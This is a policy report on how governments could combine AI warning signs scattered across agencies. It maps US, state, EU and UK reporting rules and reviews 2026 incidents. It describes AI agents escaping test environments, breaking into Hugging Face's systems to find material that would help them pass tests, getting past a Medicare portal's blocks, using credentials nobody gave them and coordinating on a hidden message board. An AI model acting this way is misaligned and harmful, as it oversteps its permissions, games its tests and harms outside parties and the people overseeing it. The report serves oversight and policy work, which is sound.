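# How governments could combine AI warning signs held by different agencies

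## What an AI warning sign is, and why one agency rarely sees enough

An AI warning sign is an observation that gives some evidence, but not proof, that a harmful AI development is under way or coming. Many government agencies gather these signs. Regulators receive reports from AI companies, security services watch networks and foreign states, and public institutes test new models, so each agency sees only some of the signs. The question is whether a government would learn more by combining them, and what it would have to give up to do so.

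In a hypothetical case, an AI company tells a regulator on Monday that a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long programming tasks by itself, tried to use a password nobody had given it during an internal trial. The company blocked the attempt, changed a setting and classed the event as minor. On Wednesday, a security service notices large encrypted transfers from a commercial data centre to rented servers abroad. Backups and ordinary crime look like this too, so an officer logs the transfers and takes no further action. On Friday, a public test institute finds that the company's newest model can copy its own files to another computer in three of ten attempts inside a sealed test environment, which the previous model never managed. The institute records this as progress in a skill it expected to improve.

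None of these officials has been careless. But suppose the company rents space in that data centre. The three reports could then mean that an agent got out of its environment and took a copy of itself along. They could also describe three unrelated events within five days, which would be the right explanation most weeks. Nobody in government can even consider the first possibility, because nobody has all three reports.

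### Terms

The regulator, the security service and the institute are holders, meaning agencies that have a given piece of information, whether or not they see its importance. Pooling means bringing information from several holders to one place where someone can compare it. Synthesis is working out what the pooled information means taken together. People often confuse the two, which causes trouble. Putting all three reports in a shared folder is pooling, but quite possibly nobody who opens the folder will ask who rents the data centre. If the work goes well, it produces a single assessment, which is one written judgment for decision-makers that draws on all holders and gives probabilities, a level of confidence and any dissents.

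Noise consists of observations that look like warning signs but have innocent or unrelated causes. It is hard to identify because whoever holds the observation doesn't know its cause at the time. If Wednesday's transfers were backups, they were noise all along, but the officer had no way to tell.

Cold War warning officers distinguished between indicators and indications. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes a list of 123 types of action that a country of the Sino-Soviet Bloc might take if it intended to wage war. Each entry on the list was an indicator, and an occurrence of it was an indication. For AI, "An agent uses credentials that nobody gave it" could be an indicator, and a report that this had happened would be an indication. The list mattered because someone had to decide in advance, while things were calm, which events deserved attention.

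Three other kinds of information get confused with warning signs. The first is incidents, which are events that have already happened and either caused harm or nearly did. An incident is a warning sign only if it makes something further more likely, and many don't, such as a chatbot promising one customer a refund he isn't owed. People are probably more tempted to make the opposite mistake and dismiss an incident that is a warning sign. A former head of CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, observes in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that people can easily dismiss that summer's AI incidents because they caused no consequential harm.

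A capability finding is a test result that shows what a model can do when testers set it a task. It does not show whether the model would do the same thing unprompted, or whether anyone will ask it to. Institutes cannot rerun intelligence about foreign developers as they can a test, and the service that collected the intelligence often cannot show it to the engineers best able to judge it without revealing how it was obtained.

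All of these can be warning signs, and the former CISA head wants a single weekly council to review them all. That seems reasonable as long as nobody simply counts them, because each kind needs a different check. Reviewers have to ask what caused an incident, whether a capability finding would hold outside the test, and whether the source of foreign intelligence is reliable. Some warning signs, such as Wednesday's transfers, belong to none of these kinds.

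### Signal and noise, from Pearl Harbor to plutonium

The words "signal" and "noise" came into the study of intelligence largely through Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter examined how the United States could be so unprepared for the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 despite having so many warnings. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. Some people blamed criminal negligence by officers in the Pacific, and others suspected a plot by the President.

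Her explanation required neither. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, quotes her finding that the relevant materials were there, along with "a plethora of irrelevant ones". Some intelligence pointed to Hawaii and some to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, and earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard. The analysts worked in separate military services. Messages that now look like unmistakable warnings of an air raid were ambiguous in December 1941, some were not even consistent with one, and good evidence supported the wrong interpretations.

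This finding only partly supports pooling AI warning signs. Pooling would help with the dispersal of analysts, but it would worsen the other problem, volume, because whoever collects three agencies' reports also collects their noise. Her book is therefore a better argument for synthesis than for pooling. It is also a caution about evidence, which is why the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes her before it judges anyone for September 11. Any past disaster will seem to have had a clear trail of signals, because historians who know the outcome know which signals to pick out.

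Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a formal model to the same case. In the model, an analyst starts with probabilities for the possible states of a crisis and revises them with each new signal. She projects how the crisis may develop, then either alerts her principal or waits for more information. Waiting may bring better evidence, but it leaves less time to respond. She also weighs the harm of a false alert against the harm of a missed one. For 1941, Blum and Paté-Cornell found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was considerably informative, but people at the time misread it. The probabilities of the different attacks stayed fairly low, but Blum and Paté-Cornell think the reasoning might still have been valuable to commanders because the possible damage was so great.

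The hindsight problem also applies to this exercise, since its inputs come from people who know the outcome. Blum and Paté-Cornell also exclude from their scope the problem of reconciling several analysts' views, which a single assessment has to solve. The point about silence does apply to AI. A company that stops filing incident reports may have become safer or stopped looking for incidents, and only someone who knows how many reports to expect will notice the gap.

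Pearl Harbor is a poor model for AI in one respect, because a fleet sailing to attack has no lawful, everyday counterpart. India's nuclear programme, described in a 1979 paper by Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, is a closer parallel. India had built a research reactor and a plant for separating plutonium as part of a programme for nuclear electricity, and meant to store the plutonium for a later type of reactor. Canada and the United States had followed a similar path, so the plan looked legitimate and few people were likely to ask whether the plutonium might end up in an explosive, as it later did. Foreign help came in small transfers, which mid-level officials could approve without thinking about high policy.

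The three concluded from this that usable warning time starts, at best, when someone reliably tells the signal from the noise, not when the signal arrives. They added that an activity can signal a violation only if the activity itself is illegitimate. (They were arguing for a strict reading of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and chose their case to support it, but neither point depends on that.) Training a larger model, testing its hacking skills and moving a great deal of data between data centres are all normal for an AI company, so a report of any of them hardly stands out. In the hypothetical, warning time starts on the day someone connects the reports, so if that takes a month, the government gains no time from the company's prompt filing on Monday.

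### The argument in five premises

The case for a single assessment rests on five premises, each with a serious doubt against it.

1. *Several agencies each hold some of the signs.* The doubt is that the most telling signs may sit inside the AI companies, where no agency holds them at all.
2. *Each sign is ambiguous to a holder who sees it alone.* Some are not: an agent that breaks into another firm's servers is alarming by itself, and whoever learns of it needs speed more than partners.
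3. *An analyst learns more from the signs together than from each one apart.* Reports that look separate may go back to a single cause or a single source, in which case a stack of them adds confidence without adding knowledge.
4. *Governments can combine the signs at an acceptable legal, security and organisational cost.* A place that holds everything is a fine target for a spy, and companies may report less to a regulator once they know that a security service will read it.
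5. *The resulting assessment would change decisions.* Leaders may receive a good warning and wait anyway.

The argument needs all five premises. A government could accept the first three, which are about information, and still do better not to combine its agencies' warning signs, because the drawbacks are too great or because nobody would act on the result.

Some arithmetic on the invented case shows why premise 3 has force and how it can go wrong. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of an escaped agent at one in a thousand, and each of the three reports is four times as likely if an agent has escaped as if none has. One report raises the chance to about one in 250, which is too low to alert a minister. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 64 and raise the chance to about six in a hundred, which is still too low for an alarm but high enough to justify calling the company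 about the transfers. But the reports may not be independent. If the company was moving its systems to new servers that week, for example, the move might explain both the stray password and the traffic. Multiplying the odds by 64 would then be a mistake, and the true chance would be much closer to one in a thousand. Blum and Paté-Cornell name such dependence as one of the main sources of mathematical difficulty in their model, even though it has a single analyst who sees all the signals.

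The former CISA head is optimistic about premise 4. In the Oman Observer article, she argues that a weekly council of AI companies and security officials would need no new agency or statute. She points to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA shared threat information with technology companies during her time there. Her experience shows that competitors will meet when a government convenes them. But she is describing the work of an agency she ran, and that work concerned cyber threats, where companies and government mostly want the same thing. A company that reports on its own model's misbehaviour is in a different position. She grants that the collaborative was imperfect and had no regular schedule or power to force a decision.

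### Four ways for a warning to fail

When a government misses something, people tend to say that it failed to connect the dots. Donovan (2010), in *Signals and Noise in Intelligence*, complains that the phrase turns a hard problem into a child's game, and he has a point, because it covers at least four different failures. (The 9/11 Commission had its own four: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Those sort the causes. The division here follows the path of a piece of information, which makes it easier to see what to repair.)

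A failure to collect means that no agency ever had the information. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which employees of an AI company grow alarmed about a new system and do not know whom in government to contact. It proposes regular interviews with staff at the leading companies, a hotline staffed by trained people, and resident inspectors like those nuclear safety agencies use. A joint body that only pools information agencies already have would not help those employees.

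A failure to share occurs when one agency has information that another needs but does not get. The remedy starts with a legal gateway, a rule that permits one agency to pass specified information to another for a specified purpose. The agencies then need clearances and a channel that people actually use.

Agencies can share information and still fail to understand it. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives and tried to set them off. ASIS's *Hot Docs* (2010) records President Obama saying afterwards that the government had the information "scattered throughout the system" but had failed to connect and understand it. His adviser John Brennan said, in remarks transcribed by American Rhetoric, that no agency or individual had lacked access. His claim calls for some caution, because officials had reason to say that eight years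 of reforms to sharing had worked. Access to scattered files also doesn't mean that anyone had read them together. But if Brennan was even roughly right, more sharing rules would not have fixed the problem. The government lacked someone with the time and the explicit task of putting the pieces together.

Governments can also fail to act. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that surprise includes the dangers everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of. He also included people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. More information does not solve this problem, but naming a person who must decide might, and so might a threshold that officials agree on beforehand. The former CISA head's proposal includes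 such a person, since her council's assessment would go every week to one senior White House official who answers for what happens next.

A single assessment therefore directly remedies failures to understand, and it helps with failures to share by giving agencies a reason to share. It can do less about failures to collect and failures to act. At most, it can show what nobody is collecting and make inaction more embarrassing.

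In the hypothetical week, each agency needed to know some of what the others had seen before it had reason to share its own report. The regulator could not have known that Monday's report was worth passing on without knowing what the security service saw on Wednesday, and the security service was in the same position with regard to the institute. Telling everyone to share whatever seems important would not have helped, because nothing seemed important. An agreed list of indicators might have. According to the 9/11 Commission, the methods that American analysts developed against surprise attack begin with working out how an attack might come, then move on to identifying the telltale signs and collecting intelligence on them. If the list had included agents using credentials nobody gave them, the regulator could have passed on Monday's report without knowing what the others had. However, the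 list would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought of.

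## Which agencies see which signs

The hypothetical week involved three holders of warning signs. The United States has at least ten, and most of them learn only what a company chooses to tell them. Their roles come partly from older statutes and partly from two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026: Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive to the defence and intelligence agencies. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, published a good guide to both that month, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, and warned that the roles would probably change. Some already have, and in November the White House was reorganising its cyber structure again after a change of leadership,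 according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

### Hacking skills and software flaws

The June order is mostly about hacking, which fits its origin. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent enough that he convened the heads of the largest banks the same day. The order's central term, "covered frontier model", means a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) set using a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA, which collects signals intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models are covered after consulting the head of CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

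Developers can ask for this decision while a model is under development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The NSA gets test results on hacking ability for models whose makers cooperate. These results are valuable, and few other agencies have the staff to produce them. But the testing may not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at designing pathogens or hiding things from its trainers. The NSA also learns little from a test about what an agent did during training a few months earlier.

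The Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an intruder could use. It had already begun taking in reports when the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle, with CISA and the Department of War as partners. Gold Eagle's staff check the flaws, merge duplicates and work out which repairs matter most. Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they like, through a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University operates (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep reporting ongoing break-ins through the existing incident channels.

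A report to Gold Eagle therefore describes a flaw in a program but rarely identifies who exploited it. A careful researcher and the victim of a runaway agent might file the same report. Merging duplicates makes sense for repairs, but it could also erase a warning sign. If agents at three companies find the same obscure flaw in one week, that pattern will be lost unless someone records the number of reports.

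CISA has the closest view of the victims of cyberattacks. It defends civilian federal networks, and hospitals, utilities and banks can report break-ins to it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will make such reports compulsory, within 72 hours of a serious incident and 24 hours of a ransom payment. But the requirement won't bind anyone until there is a final rule, which was still pending in late September 2026, with its details uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

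A victim can usually tell CISA which systems an intruder entered and roughly how, but usually not which AI model was involved or whether a person was directing it. Horizon reported that CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director, so it's also unclear how many reports anyone there would read closely.

### Reports of agents that slip their controls

Until October 2026, none of these channels was meant for an event like the one on Monday of the hypothetical week, when a coding agent tried a password nobody had given it. On 16 October, NIST (the Commerce Department's standards agency), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices that create a channel for such events. "Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI. The practices define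 a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The ninth practice set out in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* is to notify the government. A company should send CISA the cyber reports the law already requires, and should voluntarily send the NSA and CAISI details of control incidents and near-misses. There are two kinds of report because a cyber incident is defined by its target, a computer system, and a control incident by its source, an AI system. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* draws this distinction and adds that one event can be both, for instance when a rogue agent compromises another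 firm's systems.

The word "uninstructed" may cause more trouble than the overlap. If an agent obeys text that an attacker hid in a web page, it counts as instructed under the guidance, so its actions are not primarily a control incident. Finding the hidden text may take weeks of reading logs. The company has to classify the event in the meantime, and its classification affects which agency hears first.

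CAISI is probably the civilian body best able to make sense of such a report, because it tests the models. It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and examines cyber and biological capabilities, among others. It has also tested foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. But CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role under the June order, and NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department. By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report, based on an unnamed White House official, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with Commerce. Staff hold most of a testing institute's knowledge, so a map of which agencies see which signs can go out of date without any change in the law.

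### Foreign AI, crime and consumer protection

NSPM-11 is mainly about getting soldiers and spies to use AI. Under its most important provision for warning signs, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, must prioritise collection and analysis of foreign AI that threatens the United States, from chips and applications to foreign governments' policies. The Director has no matching task for American models, so the government could know more about a loss of control at a laboratory in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco. However, in October the Director also took charge of coordinating federal AI policy, which may broaden the Director's view.

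The memorandum also directs the Director, the NSA and the Departments of War and Energy to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and sabotage. The partners may share threat intelligence, attack models together to find weaknesses and help vet employees. This work could easily reveal warning signs. But the agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so a company engineer might tell someone at the Department of Energy about a worrying test result without the NSA ever hearing of it.

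Another clause of the White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover degraded performance and data loss in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks. This definition suits system failures better than cases where a system competently does something unwanted. The published text never uses the term again, but the classified annex that the memorandum provides for within 90 days may. Because outsiders can't read that annex, they should be a little careful about claiming that no federal agency has a given duty.

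Testing whether an AI model can help with a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one, as well as classified facilities. The Energy Department's Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories have both, but the June order gives them no role. In August, NIST signed an agreement with the department's Office of Science. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the agreement as part of a programme to advance AI for science. The agreement covers research cooperation, not the sharing of warnings.

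Neither document names the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, or gives the FBI a task of its own. Both agencies can demand documents, which CAISI cannot. The FBI investigates computer intrusions, and the Federal Register text of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. If the FBI traces an intrusion to an AI agent that nobody instructed, there may be no crime to charge and the FBI may close the case. If the FTC suspects a company of unfair or deceptive conduct, such as advertising safeguards that don't exist, it can order the company to hand over records.

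| Holder | What it receives, and in what form | By what right, and how fast | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Scores on a classified hacking benchmark; accounts of control incidents; foreign signals intelligence | Company consent, with access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no legal deadline for incidents; its own powers abroad | Models whose makers decline; most dangers other than hacking |
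| Treasury (Gold Eagle) | Reports of software flaws, some anonymous | Voluntary, at any time | Who used a flaw, and whether an AI agent did |
| CISA | Victims' accounts of break-ins | Compulsory for federal agencies; 72 hours for critical infrastructure once the rule takes effect | Which model was involved and who was directing it |
| CAISI | Test results on US and foreign models; accounts of control incidents and near-misses | Company consent, with no legal deadline | Traffic on outside networks; whatever a company leaves out |
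| Energy laboratories | Results of classified tests, when someone brings them a model | Agreement with an agency or company | Incidents at AI companies |
| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence reports on foreign AI | Intelligence law and NSPM-11; speed depends on the source | Most events inside US companies |
| FBI | Complaints from victims; logs and devices | Voluntary complaints, then subpoenas and warrants | Events that nobody reports and that look like no crime |
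| FTC | Consumer complaints; company records | Legal demands, over weeks or months | Anything it has no reason to ask about |

The evidence above reasonably supports both the first premise, that several agencies each hold some of the signs, and the doubt about it, that the most telling signs may be inside the companies. In the United States, the agencies that might hear early can't compel a developer to talk, and the FBI and FTC, which have that power, need a reason to start asking.

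Sometimes the company will not have seen the sign either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, who found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss unauthorised actions by an agent. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. Reporting duties can't do much about missed actions, because a company has to notice an event before it can report it.

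### Duties to report in the states, the EU and the UK

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition has four branches:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
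- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

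Only the last branch works as a warning. The other three apply only after someone has been harmed, when the Office of Emergency Services has presumably already learned of the incident from the news. Another provision of SB 53 gets less attention but may be more useful. It requires large developers to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. No federal agency is entitled to receive such summaries.

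New York's RAISE Act defines an incident in much the same way but sets a shorter deadline for reporting it. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks. Illinois lawmakers have taken up incident reporting too, in SB 315. As more states join in, reports will be spread across more small offices, each holding a few.

In the European Union, who receives an incident report depends on whether it concerns a general-purpose model or a high-risk system. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable models) to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where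 the incident happened. If a recruitment tool built on a large model causes a serious incident in Spain, a Spanish authority may receive a report from the tool's provider and the AI Office a separate one from the model's maker. The Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 will presumably produce few reports before then.

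Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, which has no close American counterpart, lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself. The panel doesn't have to wait for someone to be injured or for a company to report a problem. But it has no automatic right to see companies' incident reports, so it may have to base its alerts on published research and what its members already know.

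| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the EU's code of practice | 2 August 2025 |
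| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations | Sector regulator | Significant effect on an essential service | 72 hours | May 2018 |

In the United Kingdom, UK AISI tests leading models, often before release, but it relies on companies' consent because it has no statutory power to require testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims of cyberattacks and learns what they tell it. By law, energy and transport operators must report serious disruptions to their regulators, firms that lose personal data must tell the Information Commissioner, and banks must keep the financial regulators informed. But an AI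 agent's behaviour triggers these duties only once it disrupts a service or exposes data.

In February 2024 the UK government described a central function in its science department that would monitor AI risks across all sectors. On paper, this is the British body that comes closest to pooling warning signs. But it had no statutory right to demand reports, so it depended on regulators to recognise when an incident in their sector was related to AI.

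### An AI agent breaks into a bank

Suppose that on a Friday night an AI agent in training at a Californian company is meant to be solving security puzzles in a sealed test environment. It gets out through an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program. It finds a national bank in Ohio that uses the same program, takes over a payments clerk's login and sends $60,000 to a cloud company to rent servers. Nobody told it to do any of this. The bank notices on Saturday morning and shuts down its payment system for a day.

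The bank sees an intruder and some odd payments, and has no particular reason to suspect AI. It has to tell its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious enough incident, and a day without payments probably counts. A phone call or an email is enough, so on Sunday the Comptroller's office knows which bank was affected, when, and that payments stopped. Other bank regulators might hear of it informally. A Federal Reserve vice chair told Congress in December 2026 that the Fed spends a lot of time with banks and partners across government to keep up with new threats (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). But she was answering a question about the security of the regulators' own computers, and it is hard to tell how much other regulators would learn informally about a particular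 break-in.

The bank must also file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects such reports. Because the bank can't name a suspect, it has 60 days to file instead of 30. The report would give FinCEN the amounts, the dates and the receiving account. Even this required report could be late. After a breach in November 2026, FinCEN took some of its own systems offline and gave relief to institutions that couldn't file, according to The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*.

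If the bank calls the FBI, investigators get the logs, including the network addresses the intruder came from. Those addresses belong to a data centre, and a subpoena would show who was renting the machines. The FBI can therefore trace the intrusion from the bank to the AI company without anyone's voluntary help, though that could take days or weeks. CISA may also hear from the bank, and would look for similar break-ins elsewhere. Gold Eagle might receive a report of the flaw in the file-transfer program. But a lawyer warns in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that sharing vulnerabilities with Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, so the bank may leave the software's maker to report the flaw.

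Meanwhile, on Monday, engineers at the AI company find that an agent has been contacting machines outside its test environment. The event fits the October definition well, and the guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. If the company follows the guidance, CAISI and the NSA learn which model it was, what task it had and how it got out. CAISI may also have earlier test results that make the escape more or less surprising. If the NSA has classed the model as covered, it has a score for the model's hacking ability. Neither agency necessarily learns about the bank, since the company's logs may show only a connection to an address in Ohio.

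California's Office of Emergency Services probably wouldn't receive a report. The company lost control of a model, but nobody was hurt, and the $60,000 involved is far below the $1 billion threshold. The company would have to report only if the agent had deceived it in order to escape, and it would have 15 days to consider whether exploiting a flaw counts as deception. New York's law probably wouldn't require a report either. That would be a missed opportunity, because the Department of Financial Services would have received the AI company's report and, if the bank had a New York charter, the bank's report too.

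The Energy Department laboratories have no evidence, and the FTC has none until customers complain or a newspaper runs the story. The Director of National Intelligence has no information about the AI agent, but may be able to say that no foreign service seems to be behind the theft. That is unremarkable by itself, but it would be very useful to an FBI investigator who suspects North Korea.

If the agent had gone no further than the company's own network, all of these agencies would have depended on a voluntary report. Because it reached a bank, the government has plenty of information by the middle of the week. The Comptroller and the FBI know about the bank, CAISI and the NSA know about the model, and none of the four knows about both. The flaw in the file-transfer program is relevant to both, and Gold Eagle may have an anonymous report of it.

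## What the incidents of 2026 show about who knew what, and when

The invented bank noticed its intruder within a day, and most of what the government knew followed from that. Few of the real victims of 2026 noticed as quickly. AI agents interacted with an Australian health agency, the US State Department and a Philadelphia police website for weeks or months without anyone there realising it. This complicates the second premise, that each sign is ambiguous to a holder who sees it alone, because the premise assumes that the holder has noticed the sign.

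### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material that would help them pass. Most of the dates below come from a chronology that OpenAI, the party with the most to lose, published on 26 August.

Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents were swapping notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They shut it down, and OpenAI told the maker of the server's software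 about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these as missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response, and that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board meant. The company had all of this evidence in its own files, under one management, and still didn't put it together in time, which suggests that a shared government database may not be enough on its own.

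On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI had another internal alarm, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face's own investigation had already led it to replace two of those credentials, and had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Within a day the two companies knew they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

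The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for the second premise. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had been. The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing lists, without any government involvement.

OpenAI's chronology lists technical events but not calls to officials, so it doesn't show whether anyone called CISA or CAISI before the news came out. Agencies that hadn't been told earlier could have learned of the break-in from the news on 16 July, and of the agents' role on 21 July. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, according to Axios, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

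OpenAI also commissioned an analysis from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The sightings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July all fall outside those dates, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by day and hour.

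During an internal test on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

According to Information Age, the agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That is hard to reconcile with its September report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agent's visits to the institute and two state agencies "entirely normal". If the later account of a failed attempt is right, two Australian agencies may have had traces of the same agent from the same morning. But public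 websites reject odd requests all day, and neither agency had reason to ask the other about one.

OpenAI found the incident during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had written the case up by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the time between finding the incident and notifying the agency to "validating and investigating the facts". The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* notes that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the portal by then.

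OpenAI's email went to a public tip-off address. The responsible minister admitted that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Staff found the message on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, and took the portal offline.

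The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. That afternoon someone in the minister's office had texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the institute, because "we will get asked when they were advised". He had not. His team had focused on verifying and fixing the flaw and checking for other damage, as a security team should. They also rated the impact as low, which was fair. But the institute exists to test and analyse AI models, so it was better placed than a security team to ask why the model had done this and whether other agencies should check their logs.

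The public learned of the Medicare portal case on 24 September. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include this one. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting third parties go on a slower track for security reasons. Security is a decent reason to keep an unrepaired flaw out of the news, but it doesn't explain a month's delay in telling the portal's owner.

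### Visa forms and a murder tip

During tests, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* both date all of them to 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August batch to 2025, probably by mistake. PJ Media reports that Anthropic told the department about the applications on a Thursday, which would be 8 October. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems.

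The State Department had therefore held the first form since May. An unfinished application from a stranger is a very weak warning sign, and even a consular officer who studied it closely would probably not have connected it to an AI laboratory.

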